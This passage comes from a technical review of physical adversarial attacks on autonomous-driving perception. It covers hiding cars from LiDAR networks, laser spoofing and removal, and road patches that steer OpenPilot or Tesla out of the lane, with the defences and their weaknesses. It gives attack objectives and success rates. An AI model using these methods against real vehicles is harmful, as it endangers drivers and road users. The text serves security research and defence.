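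The step size may be one reason. They ran PGD for 40 steps of one fortieth of the limit each, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all 40 steps go in the same direction. Whatever the cause, a network that withstands this version of PGD may still be easy to attack. For camera images, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* describes a stricter procedure that runs several attacks and keeps the most successful one for each input. It also shows that errors on small objects have little effect on mIoU over a whole test set, and proposes also computing the IoU for each image and averaging the results.

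For segmentation, LiDAR-SHIELD reports only mIoU, so these results give no direct evidence about vehicles. Its perturbation limits do allow a rough estimate of how hiding a vehicle would differ. An ℓ2 limit applies to the whole image, so a limit of 9 spread evenly over 64 by 1,024 pixels allows a change of 9 / 256, or about 0.035, at each pixel. An attacker targeting one car of 300 pixels could concentrate the change there and alter each pixel by about 0.52, some fifteen times as much. A network that holds up fairly well against an attack spread over the entire scan could therefore lose a single car much more easily. This estimate depends on the limit applying to the whole image, whereas the 2025 purification study, which has the same scores for LENet, describes it as applying to each pixel. The whole-image reading is more plausible because an ℓ∞ cap of just 0.5 does more damage than an ℓ2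 limit of 9.

LiDAR-SHIELD could test hiding attacks with few changes. Users who connect a network also supply its loss function, and a loss that covers only vehicle points and favours one chosen label would turn the existing PGD attack into a hiding attack. The evaluation would then need the point success rate and the out-of-band accuracy, which LiDAR-SHIELD does not currently report.

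## Hiding vehicles by changing what the LiDAR records

LiDAR-SHIELD and similar test suites edit a scan after the sensor has recorded it. An attacker in the street can interfere earlier, by changing a vehicle's outline or the laser measurements. All of these methods may hide the vehicle from the planner, but they leave different evidence in the scan, so the defences that could use that evidence also differ.

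In the roadside attack with cardboard, the LiDAR recorded points on the parked car at their correct positions, but the network labelled them ground. The scan still contains everything needed to find the car. A better-trained network, a vote among networks, or software that removes the cardboard's points could recover it. A simple geometric check for anything that stands above the road might also find it without using labels.

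An attacker can also disguise the car, for instance with an odd load on its roof. The LiDAR records accurate points, but they form a shape unlike the cars in the training data. The obvious defence is to train the model on more unusual car shapes. A geometric check could also work, since the disguised car still takes up as much space as before.

If the attacker disrupts the laser measurements, few or none of the 300 points reach the network, and retraining it cannot recover them. A defence then has to work inside the sensor, treat the gap in the scan as suspicious, or rely on a different sensor.

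### An object that hides itself

Early work on disguise hid small objects rather than vehicles. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced LiDAR-Adv, which reshapes a box until a detector misses it. The target was the LiDAR software of Baidu Apollo 2.0, which uses the same kind of overhead grid as the version in the roadside study.

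The search changes the corners of the object's surface mesh to minimize

$$L(S') = L_{\text{adv}}(S') + \lambda\Big(\sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i \lVert \Delta v_i \rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the detector's confidence in the area of the object, $\Delta v_i$ is the displacement of corner $i$, and $N(i)$ is the set of neighbouring corners. The first sum keeps the surface smooth by making neighbours move together, and the second keeps the object close to its original shape. A simulated scanner computes where each beam would hit the new surface, so a LiDAR could record every point in the altered scan.

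Apollo sorts LiDAR points into grid cells, which blocks the gradient that the search for an adversarial object relies on. For example, moving a point from 0.3 to 0.4 cell widths from the centre of its cell, towards the next cell, changes neither cell's point count, so the gradient is zero. Cao and colleagues replaced the count with a soft version that divides each point among nearby cells. The same move then reduces the point's share in its own cell from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises its share in the next from 0.3 to 0.4. This gave the search a usable gradient, and the resulting objects also fooled the original software.

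LiDAR-Adv hid an object 50 centimetres across in 71% of 45 combinations of position and orientation, and one 75 centimetres across in 51%. A search without gradients hid objects of these sizes in 62% and 36%. Success rates were lower for the larger object, so the results give little reason to think the same method would hide something as large as a car.

Cao and colleagues also printed one object and drove past it with a LiDAR. Apollo's software detected it in none of 36 scans, compared with 12 of 18 for an ordinary box. The software therefore sometimes misses objects without any attack, but chance is unlikely to explain 36 misses in a row. They did not test any defences.

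### A load on the roof

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, moved from hiding an object to hiding the vehicle that carries it. They computed a single rooftop object that works on many cars and in many scenes. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one car, and the attack has to suppress them all. Its main loss is

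$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_b \text{IoU}(b^*, b)\,\log(1 - s_b),$$

where $b^*$ is the car's true box, $b$ is a proposed box and $s_b$ is the detector's confidence in it. For boxes, IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If the detector is 90% confident in two boxes, one with an IoU of 0.8 and one with an IoU of 0.2, they contribute 1.84 and 0.46 to the loss. The search therefore works hardest against the boxes that fit the car best.

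The attack hid 77.3% of the cars from PIXOR, a detector that works on a grid of occupied cells, and 80.9% from a PIXOR variant that also uses the density of points in each cell. It hid 57.5% from PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, and 32.3% from PointRCNN, which works on individual points.

Tu and colleagues suggest that PointRCNN resists the attack because every point on a car can propose a box. A nearby car has so many points that suppressing every proposal is extremely difficult, and the attack almost never succeeded close to the sensor. It succeeded far more often on distant cars, which have fewer points. This is encouraging for systems that classify each point, but they did not test a segmentation network, and cardboard beside a car changed the labels of nearly all the car's points at once.

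These figures use a generous definition of "hidden": the detector found the car before the attack and afterwards returns no box with an IoU above 0.7. If a detector places a box of the right size 75 centimetres too far forward on a car 4 metres long, the IoU is 3.25 / 4.75, or 0.68, so the car counts as hidden even though a planner would still have an obstacle to brake for. Tu and colleagues also plot detection at other thresholds, but every success rate they state uses 0.7.

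Tu and colleagues also ran these experiments in simulation, adding computed points to KITTI scans rather than scanning a real car with a real load. The added points left the car's own points in place, so a segmentation network would still receive all of them.

Everyday loads can cause the same failure. An ordinary couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from PIXOR, and an ordinary canoe hid 26.9%. Adversarially moving points on their surfaces by up to 3 centimetres raised these rates to 68.6% for the couch and 59.5% for the canoe. Part of the weakness evidently comes from a lack of cars with roof loads in the training data, which makes that part easier to correct.

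### Training against strange loads

Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR in two ways. The first places random shapes on the roofs of cars in the training scans. The second is a low-compute form of adversarial training, which takes one step of the attacker's search for each training step. It restarts the search from a new random shape every 30 steps. The table gives the percentage of cars hidden.

| Load | Original PIXOR | Random shapes | Adversarial training |
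|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form object | 77.3 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Couch | 68.6 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Canoe | 59.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Bike | 32.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

These results are stronger evidence than those for most of the segmentation defences, because Tu and colleagues computed a new free-form object against each retrained detector, whereas the attacker in the purification study by Gkillas and colleagues ignored the cleaning network. Retraining also had little effect on accuracy on ordinary scans. PIXOR's average precision, a standard detection score, was 74.37 before retraining, 74.92 after retraining with random shapes and 73.97 after adversarial training.

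Random shapes achieved most of the improvement without requiring the developer to guess how an attacker will search. Even after adversarial training, the free-form object still hid one car in nine. Tu and colleagues think a complete search at every step might close the gap, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

Their transfer results bear on the defence that Zhu and colleagues proposed, a vote among copies of one network. An object computed for one copy of PIXOR hid 53.9% of cars from a second copy with different starting weights, and one computed for the second hid 73.5% from the first, so copies of the same detector would often miss the same car. Transfer between different designs was weaker in some directions. An object made for PIXOR hid only 8.2% of cars from PointPillars, but one made for PointPillars hid 54.9% from PIXOR.

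### Points that never reach the network

A laser aimed at the sensor can remove a vehicle from the scan without changing the vehicle. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) call this a physical removal attack in *You Can't See Me*. The attacker sends false echoes that appear to come from just in front of the sensor. A LiDAR often keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse, so a false echo can replace the real one. The sensor or the driving software then discards points that are implausibly close, leaving no points in that direction.

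The removal happens before any neural network runs, so the attacker needs no gradients and no access to the network's output. The attack also requires less precision than creating a false object, because the false points only have to be too close to the sensor.

The affected region widens with distance. If the attack covers an angle $\Delta\theta$, then at distance $d$ it covers a width of

$$2d \sin(\Delta\theta/2).$$

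Cao and colleagues removed points across an angle of 45 degrees, which is 7.7 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, more than the length of a car. Against a vehicle moving at 5 km/h, they report removing 90% of an obstacle's points with a 92.7% success rate. The attack also made detection less reliable in systems that combine LiDAR with a camera.

Removing 90% of the points would leave about 30 of the 300 on the car in the example. Even if a segmentation network labels all 30 correctly, a later stage may discard such a small group as noise.

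An attacker may not need to remove that many points. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) simulated removal on stored scans by deleting or shifting all the points in sectors one degree wide. It found that detectors rely heavily on a few parts of a car. When the most influential sectors were changed first, PointPillars missed every nearby car after 30 changes, compared with 50 when sectors were chosen at random. This finding may not carry over to segmentation, which still labels each remaining point.

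Cao and colleagues tested the removal attack against two existing defences, one designed for false objects and one for hidden ones, and it succeeded against both. They then proposed two checks. Fake Shadow Detection recognized 91.2% of attacks and correctly passed 82.5% of normal cases. Azimuth-based Detection, named after the horizontal angle of a beam, recognized all attacks and passed 99.98% of normal cases.

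If each scan counts as one case and the sensor makes ten scans a second, the first check would raise nearly two false alarms every second. The second would raise one about every eight minutes, which is still frequent if each alarm makes the car stop. Such a check also detects the attack without recovering the hidden vehicle. It would show only that part of the car's view is unreliable, so the car would have to slow down or use another sensor.

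### Newer sensors and faster cars

Many spoofing experiments used the same older model of LiDAR. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognizable pattern, called a fingerprint, to distinguish their own echoes from other light. A 2024 study by Sato and colleagues examined how much this helps. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, these features make it hard to inject a chosen pattern of points because the attacker can no longer synchronize false echoes with the sensor. But Sato's study also identified a removal attack on newer sensors that needs no synchronization.

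An attacker can hide a real car by making the LiDAR record any wrong distances for it, but creating a fake car requires placing each point at a particular distance. A security feature can therefore block most fake vehicles and still let attackers hide real ones.

A jamming attack floods the LiDAR receiver with pulses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that nearly every measurement then includes several false returns, and the recorded points scatter at random. The sensor may still record many points in the direction of the car, but they no longer form the car's shape.

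Cleaning such a scan afterwards is very unlikely to work, because the scan no longer contains the true distances. The purification network of Gkillas and colleagues, for example, keeps each cleaned value near the measured one. That works if a distance is off by half a metre, but if the sensor has recorded 31 metres for a car at 12 metres, the cleaned value stays near 31. *Neural Reconstruction* therefore proposes working from the full waveform, the record of returning light over time from which a LiDAR normally extracts a distance. The waveform may still contain the real echo among the false ones. Point clouds do not include the waveform, so a developer could not add this defence by changing only an existing segmentation network.

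The car's speed also makes the attack harder. At ten scans a second, a car moves 14 centimetres between scans at 5 km/h and almost a metre at 35 km/h. The attacker has to keep hitting a small sensor as it moves, from far enough away to affect the car before it can stop. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out that earlier demonstrations took place under controlled conditions and left open whether the attacks would work at realistic speeds and distances. They built a system that tracks the sensor on a moving vehicle and keeps the laser on it, and designed an adaptive removal attack that can work even against sensors with fingerprinting. The low speeds in the earlier experiments are therefore less reassuring than they were in 2022.

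### A gap that looks like a car

Removing points from a LiDAR scan can also make a detector report a car that is not there. *Invisible but Detected*, by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, demonstrates this on an empty road with an attack called Shadow Hack. Any object leaves a "shadow" in a point cloud, an area behind it that the beams cannot reach. A flat surface that returns almost no light to the sensor leaves a similar gap, and some detectors report a car because of it.

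The cause is how the training data was labelled. KITTI's annotators drew boxes around cars even where other objects hid them from the scanner. Of 28,242 car boxes, 332 contain no points and 2,820 contain ten or fewer. Detectors trained on these examples can learn to infer a car from missing points. In a test with a real scanner, PointPillars detected a nonexistent car in every scan at 10 metres and in 98% of scans at 15 metres, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 metres. The attack failed against PointRCNN and against detectors trained on two other datasets, nuScenes and Lyft.

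Shadow Hack removes points, but it belongs with attacks that invent vehicles because it does not hide anything. A segmentation network would have no points in the gap this leaves to label as vehicle. The attack could still be dangerous, since it could make a car brake for no reason.

Kobayashi and colleagues propose a check that counts the points inside each detected box, ignoring a thin layer near the ground, and deletes boxes with too few points. With suitable settings, it stopped the attack in all 111 test scans and left detection accuracy on KITTI practically unchanged. At stricter settings, it sometimes deleted real vehicles from the LiDAR results, though a camera still detected them.

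That side effect could matter more under a removal attack, which leaves a real car with almost no points. A detector trained on KITTI might still infer the car from the gap, and the check would then delete it. Nobody has tested the check against a removal attack, but the example shows how a defence against one error can make the opposite error more likely.

### Segmentation as a defence against invented vehicles

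A defence that uses segmentation involves a similar tension. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks that use lasers to make a false car appear a few metres ahead of the victim. A real car at that distance produces around 2,000 LiDAR points, but 60 false points were enough to fool three detectors more than 80% of the time.

The detectors don't account for what should lie in front of and behind a car. Sun and colleagues took 100 cars from KITTI scans that had few points because other objects partly blocked them, and moved those points to an open spot close to the sensor. All three detectors still reported every car, usually with almost the same confidence, even though a real car there would have blocked many more beams. Training on examples of the attack helped little. On PointPillars, it lowered the attack's success rate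 from 83.6% to 70.1%, and detection of the most heavily hidden real cars fell by over 10 points.

The false car is easier to recognize in a range view because its points are scattered among pixels that show the road and buildings behind, while a real car fills a solid patch of near pixels. Sun and colleagues therefore propose sequential view fusion, which first runs a segmentation network on the range view to score how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. The detector then receives these scores along with the points. This design cut the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 2.3%.

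Points on real vehicles scored about 0.73 on average, while false points that had fooled Apollo's detector averaged below 0.08. When Sun and colleagues let the attacker target the segmentation network directly, the false vehicles still scored below 0.2.

This adaptive attacker could only rotate a fixed set of points and move it nearer or farther, not rearrange the points within it. Sun and colleagues also assumed at most 200 false points, the limit of their equipment. They accept that an attacker with about 1,500 well-placed points could make a false car that no network could distinguish from a real one. *Navigating Threats* describes a later attack, PLA-LiDAR, that can inject thousands of points.

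Within those limits, the defence works against invented vehicles. But the experiment only shows how hard it is to raise a score from 0.08 towards 0.73. Hiding a car requires lowering the scores of real points, which Sun and colleagues did not test. The roadside search had a similar effect on SqueezeSeg, another range-view network, which labelled 77% of vehicle points as ground. The segmentation network also cannot score points that the attacker has removed.

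Relying on segmentation could make hiding vehicles easier. Suppose a system accepts a vehicle only if both the detector and the segmentation network recognize it. If attacks on each network succeed independently 10% of the time, a false car is accepted in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, but a real car disappears in 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, because only one network has to miss it. Sequential view fusion does not apply such a strict rule, but its detector learns to depend on the segmentation scores, so a low score for a real car could weaken the detection.

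CARLO, another defence from the same study, has already failed in this way. It rejects any box from the detector that has too much empty space inside or too many beams passing through it, which reduced the success rate of false cars to 5.5%. However, it was one of the two defences that did not stop the removal attack in *You Can't See Me*. CARLO can only reject boxes, and a vehicle without points is unlikely to have one.

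Even without an attack, sequential view fusion lowered PointPillars' average precision on moderately difficult cars from 76.87% to 74.12%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure and say that the few additional missed cars would not affect driving. They also argue that if an autonomous car cannot tell a false vehicle from a real one, it is safer to brake. That rule is sensible when the car detects an obstacle, but the car has no reason to apply it when a vehicle is hidden.

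## Road-surface attacks on steering

Many production cars use a camera to steer themselves, and a pattern on the road surface can make the software steer out of the lane. The attacker aims to move the car sideways and doesn't need to hide any objects, so the car can crash even when its software recognizes every vehicle around it.

### From the road image to the steering wheel

Automated lane centring keeps a car in the middle of its lane while a human driver supervises. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe the usual design. The software crops the camera image to the road ahead, a neural network finds points on the left and right lane lines, and a further step fits a curve through each set. A controller then plans a path midway between the curves and calculates the steering angle that best follows it. The car turns its steering wheel at a limited rate, which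 was at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds in the system that Sato and colleagues attacked.

An end-to-end system uses one network to compute a steering angle or a path from the camera image. It may have no separate estimate of the lane lines for other software to check.

The limit on the steering rate gives some protection against brief errors. A new image arrives every 50 milliseconds, so one misleading image can turn the wheel by at most 1.25 degrees. According to Sato and colleagues, this moves a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. But if every image adds another 1.25 degrees in the same direction, the displacement after $n$ images is roughly

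$$y_n = 0.3\,\text{mm} \times (1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2) = 0.3\,\text{mm} \times \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}.$$

After 10 images, or half a second, the car is 12 centimetres off its path. After 20 images it is 86 centimetres off, because each turn of the wheel adds to the earlier ones and each change of heading keeps carrying the car sideways.

An attack counted as a success if it moved the car sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road within 2.5 seconds. A car about 2.1 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.735 metres to spare on each side. By the formula above, it would move that far in 19 images, just under a second.

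### Bending the lane

The attack uses a printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair. The real lane lines stay visible, and the attacker can change only the pattern of grey stains between and around them.

An attack on a classifier raises or lowers class scores, but a lane detector returns curves. An attacker would ideally compute how each stain affects the steering angle, but the controller is not differentiable, so no gradient passes through it. Sato and colleagues instead use the slope of the planned path. If $\rho_t(d)$ is the sideways position of the path at distance $d$ ahead in image $t$, with left as positive, the loss for an attack to the left is

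$$L = -\sum_t \sum_d \rho'_t(d) + \lambda \sum_t \lVert \Omega_t \rVert_p .$$

The first term bends the path to the left. In the second, $\Omega_t$ is the visible change to the road in image $t$, and a larger $\lambda$ produces fainter stains. For an attack to the right, the first term changes sign. (The paper reverses the sign of the whole expression between left and right, which would reward stronger stains in one of the two cases.)

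Suppose the planned path runs straight ahead, with a slope of zero everywhere. If the patch raises the slope to 0.05 at every point, the path lies 1 metre to the left at a distance of 20 metres, and the controller steers left to follow it.

### A patch that changes its own view

As soon as the patch works, the car moves, and the camera then records the patch from a different position. A patch computed only from a normal drive would therefore suit views that the attacked car never has. The search takes thousands of steps, far too many to drive a real car after each one, so Sato and colleagues record a single drive without an attack and predict how the view would change:

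$$X_t = \text{view}(V_t, P, S_t - S^0_t), \qquad \tau_t = \text{ALC}(X_t, S_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = M(S_t, \tau_t) + \varepsilon_t .$$

$V_t$ is the recorded image converted to a view from above, and $P$ is the patch. $S^0_t$ is the car's position, heading and speed in the recorded drive, and $S_t$ is the same state under attack. The first formula adds the patch, shifts and rotates the image to match the attacked car's position, and converts it back to the camera's view. The lane-centring software (ALC) then calculates a steering angle $\tau_t$, and a simple model $M$ of the car's motion gives the next position. Random noise $\varepsilon_t$ makes the patch less sensitive to errors in the motion model.

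The motion model makes the attack much more successful. A comparison patch, optimized for random shifts of viewpoint in a single image, succeeded in 50% of scenarios at the largest size tested and in none at the smallest. The full method succeeded in 100% at the largest size and 66% at the smallest. Sato and colleagues also tried painting a plain white line over the same area, and kept the best position they tried. This worked in 54% of scenarios at the largest size but only 2.5% at the smallest, so an extra line has little effect on this system if it is short and the real lane lines are visible.

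### From recorded drives to a real Camry

All the tests used OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system that owners can add to many car models. Each test used a substitute for some part of a real attack.

| Test | Real | Simulated or missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Camera images | Patch and the car's movement | Car left its lane in 97.5% to 100% |
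| Miniature road | Printed patch, camera | Moving car | Steering of 24.5° to the left, against 23.4° predicted |
| Driving simulator | Lane-centring software | Road, patch and car | Collision from all 18 starting positions on both roads |
| Toyota Camry | Car and its safety features | Patch | Collision in 10 of 10 runs |

The recorded scenarios came from 40 short clips of driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. Each clip was tested with one attack to the left and one to the right. In successful attacks, the car left its lane after an average of about 0.9 seconds. The car's movement was simulated with the same motion model that the search had used to design the patch, which favours the attack. However, when Sato and colleagues shifted the simulated car by an average of one metre from its predicted positions, the success rate was still at least 95%.

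The miniature-road experiment tested whether the pattern still works when printed and seen through a camera. Without the patch, OpenPilot steered 0.9 degrees to the right. With it, OpenPilot steered 20 to 24 degrees to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from the equivalent of sunset to an overcast midday. The camera stood still, so this test doesn't show whether the errors would build up in a moving car.

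For the Camry, Sato and colleagues fed OpenPilot the lane-detection errors they had recorded in the simulator. They drove at about 28 mph on a quiet dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane departure warning did not activate because it relied on the same faulty lane detection. The forward collision warning came on in five runs, 0.46 seconds before impact on average, when the car was about 6 metres from the boxes. The automatic emergency brake never engaged.

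Sato and colleagues think the emergency brake failed because Toyota sets it to act only when a collision is extremely likely. The brake might also respond less to empty cardboard boxes than to a truck or a concrete barrier, so its ten failures in ten attempts may overstate the problem. No real car drove over a real patch in this study. Separate tests support each step from the printed pattern to the collision, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge they did not test the whole sequence on a road.

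### Cleaning the image or checking the lane

Sato and colleagues tested five defences that alter the camera image before lane detection, including compression, blurring and added noise. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but made the car leave its lane in normal driving. At settings that did not impair normal driving, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios. These defences mainly target changes too faint for people to see, whereas the patch uses visible stains that look harmless.

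A second source of lane information, such as LiDAR or a detailed map, could help more. LiDAR can find lane lines independently of the camera because paint reflects a laser differently from asphalt, and a map can store where the lines should be. Sato and colleagues note that production lane-centring systems generally had neither, because of cost. A map check could raise false alarms whenever the car misjudges its position.

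The researchers could not test closed systems such as Tesla's. Patches made for one of three differently designed OpenPilot networks worked on the others in 63% of cases on average, so transfer to another company's network is plausible but far from certain. The team informed 13 companies that develop lane centring, and 10 replied and began investigations, according to UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research* (2021). The university does not say what those companies found or changed.

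### False lanes on a Tesla

The evidence from a Tesla involves a real car reacting to real markings, but far fewer measurements. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road led a car on Autopilot into the oncoming lane. Sophos quotes the researchers as saying in the lab's technical report that lane recognition was robust in ordinary conditions, but that the car's driving decision relied only on the camera's view of the lanes.

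Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), explain how to find such markings automatically. Several of them worked at the same lab. This was a black-box attack, but it required extensive reverse engineering. They located the camera image and the network's picture of the lanes in the memory of a Tesla Model S, which let them alter the first and observe the second. They then searched for a marking $x$ with the highest score

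$$S(x) = \frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{perturb}}(x)},$$

where $V_{\text{lane}}$ adds up the strength of the false lane in the output and $V_{\text{perturb}}$ adds up the brightening of the camera image. Making a marking twice as bright improves the score only if the false lane becomes more than twice as strong. Of five search methods, the most efficient was particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best ones found so far.

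On five camera images with different lighting and ground, the search always created a false lane where the network had found none. The car's camera also detected markings on a real road as a lane, in both bright and dark conditions. Jing and colleagues conclude that the network is too sensitive to faint lines. This sensitivity might help on roads with worn paint, but it also makes a false lane easy to create.

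Jing and colleagues ran their driving test at a crossroads, where the real lane lines end. The car, steering itself at about 40 km/h, swerved along the false lane and ended up 5.1 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane. They describe one drive and give no success rate. The result is consistent with the poor performance of painted lines against OpenPilot, because no real line at the crossroads competed with the false one.

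They suggest rejecting lane lines that are much smaller than real ones or turn too sharply, and checking the car's position with other sensors. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and stressed that drivers must pay full attention. It didn't mention a plan to fix the weakness.

### Whether a driver could take over

Tesla had answered the 2019 report in the same way. In a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with the findings, Tesla called the lane attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. Elon Musk was more complimentary, calling the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post.

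Sato and colleagues designed their attack around this argument. They assume an average driver reaction time to a hazard of 2.5 seconds, and their patch moves the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds. Drivers could take over earlier if the patch looked suspicious, but in a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% said they would do so for the most conspicuous version, and fewer than 15% for the two fainter ones.

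The timing of the Tesla test is less convincing. Jing and colleagues say the car moved 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that drivers need to react to unexpected events. A car at 40 km/h would take exactly that long if it were already pointing 30 degrees away from the direction of the road, so the number appears to come from a calculation. A car starting on a straight course would have to accelerate sideways at about 12 metres per second squared to move that far in 0.918 seconds, which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The real swerve must have lasted longer, and an attentive driver might have had time to respond.

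In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added a simulated driver who could intervene. They ran a newer version of OpenPilot (0.9.7) in a driving simulator and changed its predicted path curvature by 3% as the car crossed the supposed patch. Without any intervention, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in all 120 runs, which covered six traffic situations. The table gives the share of these accidents that the driver alone prevented.

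| Reaction time (seconds) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | 77.5% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 40.0% |

At a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which Sato and colleagues consider too slow, the driver prevented almost half the accidents. The injected error may have moved the car out of its lane more slowly than the original patch did, though Chen and colleagues do not report the time to departure. Their attack also changed the desired curvature but not the detected lane lines, so the simulated driver, who reacts to a lane departure warning or a short predicted distance from the line, had accurate information. In the Camry, the attack had disabled the lane departure warning.

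Emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented 40.8% of the accidents, but mostly by luck. Each situation included a vehicle ahead, and the car accelerated towards it so hard that the brake engaged before the car could leave its lane. Sato and colleagues tested roads with no vehicle close ahead, where this could not happen. When the road had a quarter of its normal grip, as on ice, the share of accidents that a driver and the built-in safety checks could prevent fell from 47.3% to 18.3%. The driver is therefore a partial defence that depends on alertness and the weather.

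### Networks that steer directly

Attacks on end-to-end driving networks do not have to target the lane lines. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and Gill (2019) painted black lines on a simulated road and let the network steer. The lines were highly effective in right turns and less so on straight roads. This may be because the network already has to produce a large steering angle from its visual input in a turn, which gives a misleading line more to disturb.

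Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, went on to "hijack" the car, making it follow a path the attacker chose. They searched for the lines with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. This method is useful when each trial is slow, as a complete simulated drive is. Unlike Sato and colleagues, they targeted the car's course directly, without a substitute such as the slope of a lane. But they ran the whole study in simulation and tested research networks, not a production system.

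*Off the Rails* (June 2026) suggests that newer end-to-end planners fail differently. It describes attacks on four planners that generate candidate paths and then score them. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four. The cars never left the road or drove the wrong way, and the harm came mainly from frontal collisions. A planner that scores paths may still reject those that leave the road while misjudging the danger straight ahead.

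In the same study, a patch with a random texture scored a 100% success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate, which shows that success rates can easily mislead. Another planner, GTRS-Dense, had a collision rate of at most 3.7% under patch attacks over all the recorded drives. Digital attacks did much more damage to GTRS-Dense, which suggests that the low rate is due more to the difficulty of making one patch work everywhere than to the planner's robustness.

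### Whether the older attacks still work

No test settles whether road-surface attacks work on the systems that people drive now. The Tesla results come from software released in 2018, and Sato and colleagues attacked versions of OpenPilot from 2019 and earlier. Chen and colleagues used the much newer OpenPilot 0.9.7, but they injected the errors that an old patch had caused. Their simulations show that this version would leave the lane if its curvature were wrong, but not whether the patch would still make it wrong.

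OpenPilot's design has also changed, and version 0.9.7 predicts the desired curvature directly from the camera image. A patch computed to bend an older network's lane lines might therefore have little effect on it. However, an attacker with access to the new network could compute the gradient of its predicted curvature with respect to the road image without the substitute loss, which may make the general method easier to apply.

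Attacks on lane detection also use methods other than computed patches. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), the attacker tampers with the training data so that an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, later makes the system detect the wrong lane. The tests included physical vehicles, but the attacker needs access to the training process, which a person at the roadside does not have. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists other methods that use shadows, tyre marks and projected lines, and examines systems that map the road as the vehicle drives. *LanEvil* (2024) provides a benchmark for such visual illusions, in which training on hard examples improved robustness to lighting effects by only 3.76%.

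Ordinary benchmarks are little help in judging which designs are safer. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four types of lane detector and found that the usual accuracy scores do not reflect how well a car stays in its lane under attack. A score averaged over lane points does not distinguish scattered errors from a consistent shift to the left, though only the shift steers the car off the road. The mIoU hides a missing car for a similar reason. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) therefore calls for tests on real hardware in which the car's reactions affect what its sensors detect next.

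### Steering errors and class errors

The road patch changes a network's output for real lane lines that remain visible, much as the cardboard beside a parked car changes the labels of the car's own points, which also remain visible. Both attacks depend on a search, since random cardboard had little effect on the labels and a random texture did not raise the planners' collision rates.

Errors build up differently in the two attacks. A LiDAR segmentation network labels each scan separately, so the error is no larger after 20 scans with the same wrong label than after one. The harm comes from the distance the car travels in the meantime, which is 2 metres per scan at 45 mph. In the attack on lane centring, the error accumulates in the car's position. If the patch stops working early enough, the controller can steer back to the middle of the lane, but a car that recognizes an obstacle late cannot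 recover the braking distance it has lost.

The cardboard attack also avoids the hardest part of designing a road patch, which is modeling how the car moves in response to the attack. An attacker who hides a parked car wants the approaching car to continue as if the road were empty, so its LiDAR will record scans close to those from an ordinary drive. Zhu and colleagues could therefore use recorded scans without a motion model. Their other attack relabels road as vegetation. If it changed the car's speed or course, later scans would differ from the recorded ones, and the search might need a motion model like that of Sato and colleagues.

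Flat paint transfers poorly to LiDAR because it hardly changes the shape of the road. Suppose a LiDAR 1.7 metres above the road measures a spot 15 metres away. A layer of paint 2 millimetres thick shortens that measurement by about 2 × 15 / 1.7 = 18 millimetres, which is close to the ordinary noise of a rotating scanner, and raises the measured point by only 2 millimetres. The input to a network that uses only coordinates would barely change.

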